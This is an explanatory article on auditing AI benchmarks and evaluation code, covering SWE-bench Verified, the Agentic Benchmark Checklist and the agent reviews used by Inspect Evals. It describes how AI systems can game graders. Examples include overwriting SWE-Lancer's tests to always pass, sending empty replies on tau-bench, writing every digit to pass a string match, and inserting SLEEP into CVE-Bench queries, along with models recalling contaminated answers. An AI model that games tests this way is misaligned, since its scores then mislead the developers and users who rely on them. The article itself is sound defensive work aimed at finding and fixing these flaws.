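# Language-model agents as auditors of AI evaluation code

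## What an AI evaluation consists of and what an audit checks

An AI evaluation, or benchmark, is a set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring an AI system's answers. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and other people use them to judge what the model can do. Older evaluations were mostly lists of questions with an answer key. Many current ones instead give tasks to an agent, which is a language model that can use tools to open files, write code and run commands, and a program then scores the result. This kind of evaluation is itself software, and mistakes in it can make a system look more or less capable than it is.

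An audit is a review of the evaluation itself. People have long done this by reading through the tasks, and since 2025 researchers have given much of that reading to language-model agents. How much to trust the result depends on the question the audit is meant to answer. An agent that judges the quality of evaluation code well could still miss that an AI system can earn a score without doing the task, or that the evaluation doesn't measure what its authors claim.

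### The parts of a task

*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares a task to a timed exam. The AI system receives an instruction, the text of the problem. It works in an environment, which is a container (a sealed-off software setup that should start out the same every time) with certain files, tools and network access, and with limits on time and memory. The task's creators also keep a reference solution, the answer or program that they treat as correct. A grader, which can be tests, a script or a judging model, turns the system's answer into a score. Other writers call the reference solution an "oracle", a "gold program" or "ground truth", and the grader a "verifier" or "scorer".

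An invented task shows what can go wrong. Its environment contains a file, trips.csv, that lists ten bike-share trips. Five casual riders rode for 0.2, 0.4, 15, 18 and 21 minutes, and five members rode for 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 minutes. The instruction is to calculate how many minutes longer a typical casual trip is than a typical member trip, and to write the number to answer.txt. The reference solution is a short script, and the grader compares answer.txt character by character with a stored copy of the script's output.

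This first draft has something wrong in every part.

The word "typical" in the instruction is ambiguous. If it means the median, casual trips last 15 minutes and members' trips 11, so the answer is 4. The averages are 10.92 and 11 minutes, which would make casual trips slightly shorter. Two competent analysts could choose different readings, and the grader will fail at least one of them. The authors change "typical" to "median".

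The script in the reference solution takes the middle row of each group as the median without first sorting the rows, so its output depends on the order in which the trips were entered. The authors replace this step with a library function that computes the median.

A grader that matches text exactly will fail an answer of "7" if the stored output is "7.0". *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking that a text-matching grader accepts equivalent ways of writing the same answer.

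The environment's container downloads trips.csv from the city's website each time it starts. Once the city adds new trips, the stored answer no longer matches the correct one. Buchanan and colleagues call this task drift. Putting a fixed copy of the file in the container prevents it.

After these repairs the reference solution looks like this:

```
import pandas as pd
trips = pd.read_csv("trips.csv")
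trips = trips[trips["minutes"] >= 1]
medians = trips.groupby("rider")["minutes"].median()
answer = medians["casual"] - medians["member"]
print(answer, file=open("answer.txt", "w"))
```

And the grader is a single line, which passes any file that contains the digit 7:

```
passed = "7" in open("answer.txt").read()
```

An auditor can find this defect only by comparing the instruction with the script. Read alone, the instruction seems complete and the script seems reasonable, including the line that drops trips of under a minute (presumably by people who unlocked a broken bicycle and put it straight back). With those trips dropped, the casual median is 18 and the script's answer is 7. But the instruction doesn't mention dropping them, so an AI system that follows the instruction exactly answers 4 and fails.

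Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, attribute omissions like this to "solution fixation", in which task authors have their own solution in mind and its choices seem too obvious to write down. Comparing the parts doesn't settle which one to repair. The task authors could add a sentence to the instruction or delete a line from the script, and the two repairs produce different tasks. When the fault could lie on either side, Tu and colleagues have their auditor file it under the instruction, because assumptions most often go undocumented there.

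### Three kinds of review

Suppose the authors stop there and send the bicycle task out for review. Whether it passes depends on the kind of review.

A quality check reviews whether the code runs, has tests and follows stated standards. For example, the *Evaluation Checklist* for Inspect Evals, an open collection of evaluations on the UK AI Security Institute's code pages, lists checks that an agent can carry out by reading the code. They cover code quality, unit tests, end-to-end tests, documentation and licensing. The bicycle task could do very well on all of these even if 7 were the wrong answer. The script runs without errors and its output passes the grader. A unit test confirms that the grader accepts "7.0" and rejects "9", and the documentation explains how to run everything.

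An integrity check is a review of whether an AI system can earn a score without doing the task. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, sorts such cheating into two types: solution contamination, in which the system gets information that improperly reveals the solution, and grader gaming, in which it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. The bicycle grader can be gamed because a system that writes "0123456789" to answer.txt passes without opening trips.csv. An honest but wrong answer of 17 also passes. If the stored answer were in a folder that the system could read, the task would have a contamination problem too. Researchers often call this kind of behaviour reward hacking, which *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as maximizing a score without performing the intended task.

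The flaw in the grader came from a repair. The grader had failed a correct answer because of its format, and the developers responded by making the grader accept almost anything. Buchanan and colleagues warn about fixes like this that treat the symptom, for instance by broadening an acceptance condition, and they want maintainers to check the repairs as well as the original defects.

A validity review checks whether an evaluation measures what its name and documentation claim. Inspect Evals' *Evaluation Validity Review*, a set of instructions for agents, covers whether the documentation's claims are true, whether the name is accurate, whether a model could both succeed and fail at each item, and whether the scorer checks the real outcome or a stand-in for it. Suppose the documentation presents the bicycle evaluation as a measure of "skill in analysing transport data". A skilled analyst who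 answers 4 fails, so a low score may show only that a system didn't guess an unstated filter. Even if the filter were stated, one subtraction of medians would be weak support for such a broad description.

Zhu and colleagues split validity into two conditions, and the bicycle task violates both. Task validity holds when a system can solve the task if and only if it has the capability being tested. The hidden filter violates this condition because it makes a capable system fail. Outcome validity holds when a positive result from the grader indicates success, and the string of ten digits violates this condition.

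Integrity and validity overlap. A score that an agent can get without doing the task measures little, and the Inspect Evals instructions for validity reviews include a question about whether perfect scores are possible without completing the task. Separating the two is still practical, because a reviewer can demonstrate an integrity problem by running the exploit and checking the score. A validity question, such as whether "skill in analysing transport data" fairly describes what the evaluation measures, requires judgement and can't be settled by a script.

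None of these reviews treats a task as defective just because it is hard. To separate hard tasks from faulty ones, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, ask their auditor to imagine giving only the instruction to five experienced developers in the field, and to judge whether most of them could reliably produce something the tests accept. If the developers would understand what to do but struggle to do it, the task is fine. On the bicycle task, most would probably compute 4 in a minute or two, and the tests would reject that answer.

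### Auditing is a different job from grading

Language models already serve as judges in evaluations, reading an AI system's answer and scoring it. A judge takes the evaluation as given, so if the answer is 4 and the reference answer is 7, it should mark the answer wrong. An auditor instead reads the instruction, the script, the grader and the container's setup files, looking for reasons to doubt that 7 is the right answer to expect. If the grader is a judge model, the auditor also reads that model's prompt.

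Wang, Bianchi and colleagues also say that a judge typically gives its verdict in a single step, while their auditor investigates over many steps with tools for opening files and running commands. Auditing doesn't require multiple steps or tools, however. Tu and colleagues put all the parts of a task in one prompt and get their audit from a single call to a model.

An audit produces a list of findings. A finding is one defect that the auditor reports, with its location and usually a severity grade. Reviewers following Inspect Evals' *AGENTS.md*, a file of instructions for agents that work on the collection, record the standard that the code fails to meet, the issue, the file and lines, and a suggested fix. In a useful finding for the bicycle task, the auditor would cite line 3 of the reference solution, point out that the instruction has no rule about short trips, and propose a sentence to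 add.

Auditors also differ in the evidence they get. In a static audit they read only the task's files, while in a trajectory audit they also read records of trials. A trial is one attempt by one AI system at one task. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes such a record (also called a transcript, trace or trajectory) as the complete record of a trial, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning, intermediate results and all other interactions.

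A static audit can be done before any AI system has attempted the task, but it is limited to what the auditor can learn by reading the files. If the bicycle container kills every program that uses more than a small amount of memory, the setup file may show the limit, but only a trial will show a correct script failing because of it. Trials can also expose the hidden filter. If three different systems all write "4.0" and fail, the auditor has a strong hint about where to look.

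A failure can also mislead an auditor into blaming the task, because AI systems often fail fair tasks. Tu and colleagues therefore tell their auditor not to assume that the AI system was right, and to treat its program only as one plausible interpretation of the instruction. Rerunning the reference solution is another check, and it needs no trials by AI systems. Buchanan and colleagues include it in their workflow, partly to catch drift. If the reference solution no longer passes, something around it has probably changed.

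### Scoring the auditor

Researchers test an auditor by comparing its findings with known defects. Recall is the share of known defects that the auditor finds, and precision is the share of its findings that are real defects.

Both depend on when a finding counts as a match. Suppose the known defect is the hidden filter. A finding that the reference solution drops trips of under a minute, though the instruction has no such rule, is a strict match because it identifies the same root cause. A finding that the instruction is vague about how to prepare the data is a partial match because it identifies only the right area. A complaint about the number of decimal places is not a match. Tu and colleagues treat two problems as the same if fixing one would also fix the other.

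Suppose an evaluation has 10 known defects and an auditor reports 12 findings. Six findings strictly match a known defect, two match one only partially, and four match none. Each of the eight matches concerns a different defect.

| Measure | Strict matches only | Strict and partial matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | 6 of 10 = 60% | 8 of 10 = 80% |
| Precision | 6 of 12 = 50% | 8 of 12 = 67% |

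The same audit can thus yield a figure of 50% or 80%, depending on whether partial matches count. The wider definition is also fairly loose, because Tu and colleagues use a language model to do the matching and instruct it to choose "partial" when the choice between a partial match and no match is unclear.

A worse problem with the table is that it counts the four findings that matched nothing as false alarms, when all we know is that they aren't on the list. Suppose a person checks them by hand and finds that three are real defects that the people who wrote the list had missed. Strict precision is then 9 of 12, or 75%, and the table understated it by counting those three defects as false alarms.

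Nobody has a complete list of the defects in a real evaluation. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues explain that the experts who could write one are typically the people who wrote the evaluation, and they may have overlooked the defects of interest. Researchers therefore use partial lists, such as the repairs that maintainers have made or the corrections from a second round of expert review. Precision measured against a partial list is a lower bound, provided the matches are sound. Tu and colleagues describe their own figures as "finding alignment", meaning agreement with a known set, rather than precision.

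An incomplete list of defects can make measured recall too low or too high. Adding the three new defects in the example brings the list to 13 and raises strict recall from 60% to 69% (9 of 13). But if the evaluation contains another seven undiscovered defects, the true figure is 9 of 20, or 45%. Recall is also overstated when researchers build the list from an auditor's own findings, after the evaluation's authors have confirmed them, because the list then leaves out any defect the auditor missed.

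A person can improve an audit's precision by checking each finding and discarding those that are not real. Recall is harder to improve, because someone would have to find the defects that everyone has missed.

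## Review by people: SWE-bench Verified, the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and statistical screening

People reviewed evaluations long before agents did, so their record is the natural standard for judging an agent's audit, though it's a lower standard than one might expect. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. OpenAI had software developers screen the tasks in 2024. In 2026 it had engineers re-examine 138 of them, and they found serious defects in 82 that the developers had let through.

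### Screening SWE-bench in 2024

The tasks come from SWE-bench, a larger evaluation that appeared in 2023. Each task is based on a past fix to one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A user had reported a problem (an "issue"), and a programmer had then submitted a change that fixed it (a "pull request"), along with tests. The issue became the task's instruction, the change became the reference solution, and the tests became the grader. An AI system gets the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. It passes if its change makes the failing tests succeed and doesn't break any that already worked.

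None of this material was originally written for an exam, and this causes problems. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user notices that a function ignores its "copy" setting and asks whether they have missed something. An AI system that only makes the setting work will fail, because the test requires the function to warn that the setting is being phased out, in exact wording that includes version numbers. The project's developers agreed on that wording in a discussion that the AI system can't see.

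To remove tasks like this, OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's authors and 93 developers who knew Python. Its engineers first labelled 50 tasks very carefully and used them as an entrance test. The developers who passed then reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three developers reviewing each one. They rated from 0 to 3 how underspecified the issue was and how far the tests would reject valid solutions. A rating of 2 or 3 meant that the task should be removed. The developers weren't necessarily experts in the projects, but they had time to get to know the code.

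OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, so a single developer could remove a task. This rule flagged 38.3% of the tasks for an underspecified issue and 61.1% for unfair tests. Together with other major problems, these flags removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI conceded that the filter was probably too strict, but it was willing to lose some good tasks if the remaining ones were sound. About 540 tasks remained, and OpenAI chose 500 of them. It included as many as it could of the tasks that would take more than an hour and picked the rest at random.

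GPT-4o, then a leading model, scored 16% on the original SWE-bench and 33.2% on the new set. Easier tasks could explain part of the increase, but OpenAI also found higher scores when it compared tasks of similar estimated difficulty, most clearly in the two easiest groups. At least some of the earlier failures were therefore caused by flaws in the tasks.

However, the rating form included a question about whether the tests would reject correct solutions but none about whether they would accept wrong ones. A developer who noticed that a test was easy to game could only mention it in a free-form field. In the terms of the previous section, the review covered validity mainly in one direction and included very little integrity checking.

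### What the developers had missed

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it was unclear whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they raised.

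Of the 138 tasks, 82 (59.4%) had material defects. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow, enforcing details of one particular implementation. In 18.8%, they were too wide, checking for features that the issue never mentioned. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has tests that are too narrow. The issue is a request for type information in certain diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original programmer chose and that doesn't appear in the issue. A correct solution that names the function anything else crashes the tests before they can check it. A task from the mathematics library SymPy has tests that are too wide. The original pull request fixed three separate problems with one function, but the task's creators copied only one into the instruction. Models often fixed that problem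 and then failed the tests for the other two.

Three developers had reviewed each of the 82 tasks, and none had given either of the two ratings a 2 or a 3. So 246 individual reviews missed a defect or judged it minor, even though the form included explicit questions about such defects. The comparison is a little unfair to the developers, because the engineers in 2026 looked only at tasks that a strong model kept failing, which is a good hint that something may be wrong. The two groups may also have used different thresholds for a serious defect. On the other hand, 82 out of 500, or 16%, is a minimum for the whole set, because this audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks.

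OpenAI's 59.4% refers to tests that fail correct work, and it applies to the 138 audited tasks, not all 500. The tests can also pass incorrect work. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix. The first fault lowers scores and the second raises them, and a single evaluation can have both.

OpenAI's other reason for dropping the evaluation was contamination. It used GPT-5 to probe three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) for memorized content, over 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the issue. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly call for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django, the software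 being fixed, had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

The two problems make each other worse. If a test requires a name that the instruction leaves out, a system has to guess or remember it, so the faulty tasks had partly become tests of memory. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects evaluation results, now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

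### People and agents on the same tasks

OpenAI recommended a newer evaluation, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026 because of an audit it reports in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The audit is especially useful here because people and agents reviewed the same tasks.

An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in the public part of the evaluation as suspicious. Agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and could run the tests, read the surrounding code and look at failed attempts. A researcher made the final decision. In parallel, five software engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks. They had to form a view from the instruction, the tests and the reference solution before they could see the automated analysis.

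The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, while the agents and their supervising researcher judged 200 to be broken. Where the agents had assigned a category of defect, the engineers' judgements overlapped with it in 74% of cases. The largest difference was over tests that check too little, which can let an incomplete fix pass. This was the engineers' most common complaint on 9.4% of all tasks in the evaluation, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

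OpenAI concludes that the agents were conservative and undercounted. That seems likely, but some of the extra findings could be false alarms, as OpenAI thought some were in 2024. The comparison also doesn't measure how much both groups missed, and neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had let pass.

### A checklist for agentic benchmarks

The SWE-bench reviewers went through tasks one at a time, whereas a checklist can direct a reviewer to faults in the design of the whole evaluation. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, has three parts. Two are task validity and outcome validity, the conditions that the bicycle task violated. The third is reporting, which includes whether the developers disclose known weaknesses, give measures of statistical significance and compare results with sensible baselines.

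The checklist has 43 items, according to an accompanying blog post, *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*. Zhu and colleagues drew them from their own experience, from faults that other researchers had documented, and from 17 agentic benchmarks (evaluations in which a system must act over several steps). Major AI companies had used most of the 17 when presenting new models. Typical items cover whether the environment keeps agents away from the reference answers and whether an agent could pass by listing every possible answer.

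Zhu and colleagues then assessed ten of the evaluations, giving one point for each item an evaluation satisfied. Seven had flaws in task validity and seven in outcome validity. All ten fell short on reporting, and eight were published with no acknowledgment of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

The team also designed experiments to measure how much the problems they found affected scores. One experiment used τ-bench, in which an agent plays a customer-service representative. Some customer requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. The grader counts such a task as a success if the booking database hasn't changed, so an agent that returns empty responses passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o.

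In SWE-Lancer, another programming evaluation, the tests sit in a password-protected ZIP archive that the agent can reach. The password doesn't stop the agent from listing the file names or overwriting the files, so the agent can replace every test with one that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the work.

The task in KernelBench is to write fast programs for graphics chips. Its grader runs each program on random numbers and compares the output with that of a trusted version. It varies only the numbers, not the shape of the data or its layout in memory, so a program that breaks on other shapes still passes. Zhu and colleagues re-examined a set of programs from earlier research and found that the share KernelBench counted as correct was about 31 percentage points too high.

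Other errors made scores too low. OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer, relies partly on live websites. Those sites had changed since its release, and 13 of the 46 tasks in its section on the Chrome browser no longer worked. One agent's score on that section was 28 points too low.

These findings are hard to dispute, because anyone can run an empty agent on τ-bench and check the score. The number of faults the checklist misses is much harder to estimate. Its items come largely from mistakes people had already noticed, and Zhu and colleagues accept that the list may not be exhaustive. Checking a whole evaluation against general rules is also unlikely to reveal that the instruction for one task out of 500 is missing a function name.

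### Twenty-nine experts and 445 papers

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the validity of hundreds of benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and a keyword search cut these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, removed most of these, and 29 expert reviewers screened the remaining 522 by hand. They kept 445 papers, each presenting a new or substantially modified benchmark.

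The reviewers answered a fixed set of questions about each paper. They recorded what it set out to measure (the "phenomenon"), the tasks, the scoring method, and the claims about the results. The weaknesses were widespread:

| Practice | Share of papers |
| --- | --- |
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compares results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
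| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Of the definitions that were given, 47.8% were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Bean and colleagues made eight recommendations based on these results, such as analysing models' errors to check whether they come from lacking the skill being tested or from something else, like an awkward answer format.

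They also measured how far reviewers agreed, which is rare in this field. Two people reviewed 46 of the papers, and their average agreement came to a Brennan–Prediger kappa of 0.524. This statistic corrects for lucky matches. If *p* is the share of cases in which two reviewers agree and *k* is the number of possible answers, then:

```
kappa = (p - 1/k) / (1 - 1/k)
```

The agreement score averages 0 when reviewers guess at random and is 1 when they always agree. On a yes-or-no question, a score of 0.524 would mean that two reviewers agreed on about 76% of papers. That is well above chance, but they would still disagree on about one in four. Most of the 445 papers had only one main reviewer, which Bean and colleagues say makes the reviews less robust.

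The experts were also reading papers rather than running code. Bean and colleagues examine one benchmark in detail, GSM8K, which is a set of school mathematics problems. They find it generally valid for grade-school maths and describe its answer format as simple. But other researchers looked at how a public leaderboard had graded the answers and found that the format caused most of the errors.

### Using scores to choose what people read

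*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses statistics to decide which questions experts should read first, because they can't read every question in a large evaluation. The method needs only a table of which AI systems got which questions right.

It begins with an assumption that most evaluations make without stating it. Anyone who sums up a system's performance as a single average score is treating that score as enough. Once the total is known, it shouldn't matter which particular questions the system got right. Truong and colleagues show that if this holds exactly, and if answers to different questions are independent once ability is fixed, the chance of a right answer has to follow the Rasch model, a standard formula from educational testing:

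```
P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(ability - difficulty)))
```

Each system has one ability and each question one difficulty, so the chance of success rises with ability on every question. The chances of success on any two questions therefore can't be negatively correlated across systems. A question that strong systems tend to fail and weak ones tend to pass doesn't fit this pattern, and somebody should look at it.

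One of the questions in GSM8K asks for the total price of 20 popsicles at $0.25 and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50. The answer is $7. The grader on HELM, the public leaderboard that supplied the data, accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", which follows the notation in the question. Suppose that six systems, from A (the strongest) to F (the weakest), had these results, with 1 for a pass:

| Question | A | B | C | D | E | F |
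| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary question | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Popsicle question | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Four of the six systems pass the ordinary question and three pass the popsicle question. If the results were unrelated, we would expect 4/6 × 3/6, or a third of the systems, to pass both. Only one does. The covariance is therefore 1/6 − 1/3 = −1/6, and a negative value is a warning that a question may be faulty. Truong and colleagues average a related measure, the tetrachoric correlation, between each question and all the others. They then rank the questions and send the 50 most suspicious ones to an expert.

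The team did this for nine evaluations. A psychologist who specialises in mathematics assessment reviewed two sets of maths questions, and two licensed medical professionals reviewed three medical sets. A native speaker reviewed the Thai exam, and one of AIR-Bench's original authors reviewed that safety evaluation. For general-knowledge questions, the team relied on public sources such as Wikipedia.

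In the best case, 42 of the 50 questions (84%) had real flaws. This is the highest of nine results, but a Stanford HAI news article, *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), misleadingly presents it as the precision across all nine. Still, the method found flaws that careful readers had missed. An earlier team had already revised GSM8K and marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, and the psychologist found 16 more.

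Some of the flaws would be hard to spot by reading alone. One AIR-Bench prompt tests whether models will write negative stereotypes. It is a request, in heavy slang, for a story about a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur", where "bird" means a woman. Models that misinterpreted the slang wrote about actual birds and got better safety scores.

A sound question can correlate negatively with the rest if the evaluation covers several different skills, so a negative correlation doesn't prove that a question is bad. The expert can then judge the question sound, but the correlation is still a reason to doubt that one average describes the systems well.

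The method also can't detect a faulty question that every system fails or every system passes, because the results don't vary and there is nothing to correlate. It could miss a programming task with impossible tests for this reason. OpenAI's approach of reading the tasks that a strong model keeps failing is better suited to finding such tasks. Truong and colleagues recommend using results from 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. The calculation takes about a minute for a thousand questions, but collecting results from that many models would be expensive for an evaluation in which each trial is a long programming session.

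To save the experts more time, the team tried having a language model, OpenAI's o1, review the questions first. It received each question with its answer key and several models' responses. It had to decide whether the question was valid and, if not, name the type of fault and give a short reason that a person could check. On the first 100 questions of GSM8K, human inspection found about 30 invalid, and the paper gives o1's precision as 98%.

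The 98% precision figure is a little odd, because with only about 30 invalid questions to find, one false alarm would already lower precision to about 97%. The 98% may instead be the share of all 100 verdicts that were right. About 28 of the 30 faults were grading problems like the popsicle one, where the model only has to notice that two answers mean the same thing. The trial therefore gives little evidence of how well such a model would find ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys.

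### Why authors overlook their own assumptions

In many of the defects above, the grader requires something that isn't in the instruction. One explanation is the "solution fixation" described in the previous section, where an author who rereads the instruction fills in the gap from memory.

This can happen even to people who study the problem. Zhu and some other researchers behind the Agentic Benchmark Checklist had also built CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites. When they applied the checklist to it, they found that its grader checked for one kind of attack by looking for the command SLEEP in the database log. An agent could pass by writing the word anywhere in a query, without carrying out the attack. This flaw had inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

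SWE-bench has a different history, because no one wrote its task descriptions to serve as instructions. OpenAI points out that the issues and pull requests came out of long exchanges between collaborators, who could ask each other questions, and that the tests only had to confirm one particular change. The conversation contained the requirements, but the task's creators copied only part of it. Exam questions can lose their context in the same way. Truong and colleagues found an econometrics question that begins by referring to "question 21", which the AI system never sees.

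Reading the files may give outside reviewers the same blind spot as the author, even though they don't have the author's memories. A developer who has just seen `get_annotation` defined in the pylint solution may not find it strange that the tests import it. To counter this, reviewers could write down what they would build from the instruction alone before they open the solution.

Trials by AI systems can also reveal missing requirements, since a system that hasn't seen the solution can't supply them from memory. Contamination undermines this evidence because a system that has seen the solution may pass anyway. GPT-5.2 could recall `edit_only`, so it passed that task, and anyone looking for suspicious failures would not have noticed the missing requirement.

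### Hours, cost and agreement

Human review takes a great deal of labour. The number of individual reviews follows from the published figures:

| Review | Items | Reviewers per item | Individual reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench, 2024 | 1,699 tasks | 3 | 5,097 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2026 | 138 tasks | at least 6 | at least 828 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, 2026 | 286 tasks | 5 | 1,430 |
| Bean and colleagues | 445 papers | 1, or 2 for 46 papers | 491 |
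| Truong and colleagues | 450 questions | 1 or 2 | at least 450 |

OpenAI's posts about the three programming reviews don't include hours or pay. Suppose a developer needs half an hour to read an issue, a fix and a set of tests in an unfamiliar project, and earns $50 an hour. The 2024 campaign would then have taken about 2,550 hours and cost $75 per task reviewed, before training and supervision. OpenAI used about ten individual reviews for each of the 500 tasks it kept.

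Agreement between reviewers is almost as poorly documented. The kappa of 0.524 is the only figure for agreement between people in any of these reviews, and it concerns papers rather than code. OpenAI's 74% compares engineers with agents. OpenAI's post on the 2024 campaign gave no agreement rate, but the company released the developers' annotations, so other researchers can study where the developers disagreed.

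Benchmarks also need repeated review, because websites change, models memorise answers and new systems fail in ways that reveal existing faults. Truong and colleagues suggest updating the pool of models every quarter and running their screen continuously. According to Stanford HAI, most benchmark developers agree that measurements should be more reliable, but they are often reluctant to commit to continuous upkeep.

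## Inspect Evals: agent review of submitted evaluations

Inspect Evals made agents a regular part of this kind of review. It is a public library of evaluations that run on Inspect AI, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models. The library opened in May 2024 with a handful of examples and held more than 120 evaluations two years later, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. Volunteers wrote many of them by adapting published benchmarks, so an evaluation can have defects from the original as well as new ones from the adaptation.

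Until May 2026, every new evaluation submitted to Inspect Evals had to include review reports, which the maintainers recommended producing with an agent. The library is therefore a good example of routine agent auditing, although there is very little evidence on how well the auditing worked.

Before that, people did the checking. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the process when the library had about 70 evaluations. Volunteers joined for five weeks at a time and tested each other's code in pairs. Reviewers read records of trials to confirm that a leading model or a person could complete the tasks, and to catch reward hacking. They also ran leading models on part of each evaluation and compared the scores with the original ones. Any difference of more than 5% had to be investigated. Such differences occurred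 fairly often because papers tend to leave out settings that affect the result. The manual tests had to be repeated whenever someone updated an evaluation, and Abbas and colleagues wanted to automate them.

### Who checks what

Under the checklist that followed, contributors submitted a summary of the code's quality, a validity report, and an analysis of trial records for each model tested. They could write these themselves, but Inspect Evals warned that this was "quite a lot of work" and recommended using its own instructions for agents, which it had tuned for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A human maintainer then reviewed the code, usually within a few days, and could suggest fixes before accepting it.

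| Review | Usual reviewer | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality check | Agent | Code, tests and documentation |
| Validity review | Agent | The same files, the tasks and any cited sources |
| Scan of trials | Language-model scanners | Records of AI systems attempting the tasks |
| Final review | Human maintainer | Code |

None of these checks is dedicated to integrity. The validity review includes one question about whether a system could score without doing the task, and one scanner checks the trials for signs of this.

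For the quality check, the agent reads the relevant files for each standard on a list. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations* explains many of these standards. Contributors should load a fixed version of a dataset, which would have prevented the drift in the bicycle task. They should allow for harmless format differences when comparing answers. They should include a simple program that submits the known right answers, to confirm that the grader accepts them. If a judge model compares AI systems, they should collect 50 to 100 human ratings (or ratings from a stronger judge) and use them to correct the judge model's scores.

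An agent can check most of the standards by reading the submission, but some require a trial run. For example, the step limit should give an AI system enough steps to finish the task. The maintainers recommend confirming this by having a capable model attempt the task.

Claude Code also reviews proposed changes to the library automatically. It comments only on code that the contributor has changed. The maintainers tell it to include an issue when in doubt, reasoning that they can spot a petty complaint more easily than they can notice an issue it left out. The agent can report a problem that breaks no written standard, as long as it labels this as its own opinion.

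The agent doesn't list the checks that the code passed, so a contributor can't tell whether it did those checks well. Inspect Evals acknowledges that this automatic review doesn't cover whether the evaluation works, because the agent only reads the code. Every review ends with a reminder that a person still has to approve the change.

### The validity review, step by step

The validity review has its own instructions. The *UKGovernmentBEIS* page on SkillsMP, an outside catalogue of agent instructions, dates their last update to 30 April 2026. The instructions are meant as guidelines, and the maintainers tell the agent to investigate anything that seems wrong, even if no step covers it. The agent writes a report but doesn't change the evaluation.

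The agent gathers context by reading the main program, the prompt, the grader, the documentation and the environment's setup files. It records which tools the AI system gets and what counts as success. If there are only a few tasks, it reads all of them; otherwise, it reads a representative subset. It also notes warning signs in the data, such as filler text in place of real content, or a description of password storage that doesn't match how such systems work.

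Reading a subset is a sensible way to save time, but it limits what the review can find. The faulty pylint task was one of 500 in SWE-bench Verified, so an agent that read 50 tasks at random would have a one in ten chance of even opening it.

Before looking at the details, the agent lists every claim it could verify, including where the data came from, how a technique works, what the evaluation tests, and any performance figures. Inspect Evals tells the agent not to skip claims that seem obviously true, because a fabricated evaluation will contain some true claims that make the false ones more believable.

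The agent then compares each claim with the code and data. If the documentation credits a public dataset, there should be code that loads it. If the tasks are written directly into the program, the agent looks up the dataset where it can and compares its format and style with those of the tasks. An evaluation that is supposed to detect multi-step attacks must contain some. If the claimed accuracy is 95%, the agent checks whether that figure came from this code or from a different program on different data.

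The agent enters the results in a table with a severity for each problem. One sample row in the instructions concerns a "non-erasable scar", which the agent rates as High because the operation can easily be reversed. The example is odd enough that it may well come from a real submission.

The agent checks whether an evaluation's name and description match what its tasks test. For example, an evaluation called "Compassion" shouldn't consist only of questions about animal welfare in travel, and one called "Critical Infrastructure Hacking" shouldn't contain only basic security puzzles.

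A less obvious mismatch occurs when an evaluation is meant to measure a model's behaviour but only measures what the model says about itself. For example, an evaluation of "power seeking" may only ask a model whether it would seek power, without giving it any tools or opportunity to do so. The experts who reviewed 445 benchmark papers faced similar questions, but the agent can also check the code.

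**Testing the dataset.** For each kind of task, the agent considers whether success and failure are both possible. To check that success is possible, it traces the path from the prompt to a correct submission and looks for the files, tools and services needed at each step. It only has to confirm that nothing is missing, not solve the task. This check should catch the bicycle task's hidden rule about short trips, which a model needs but has no way to discover.

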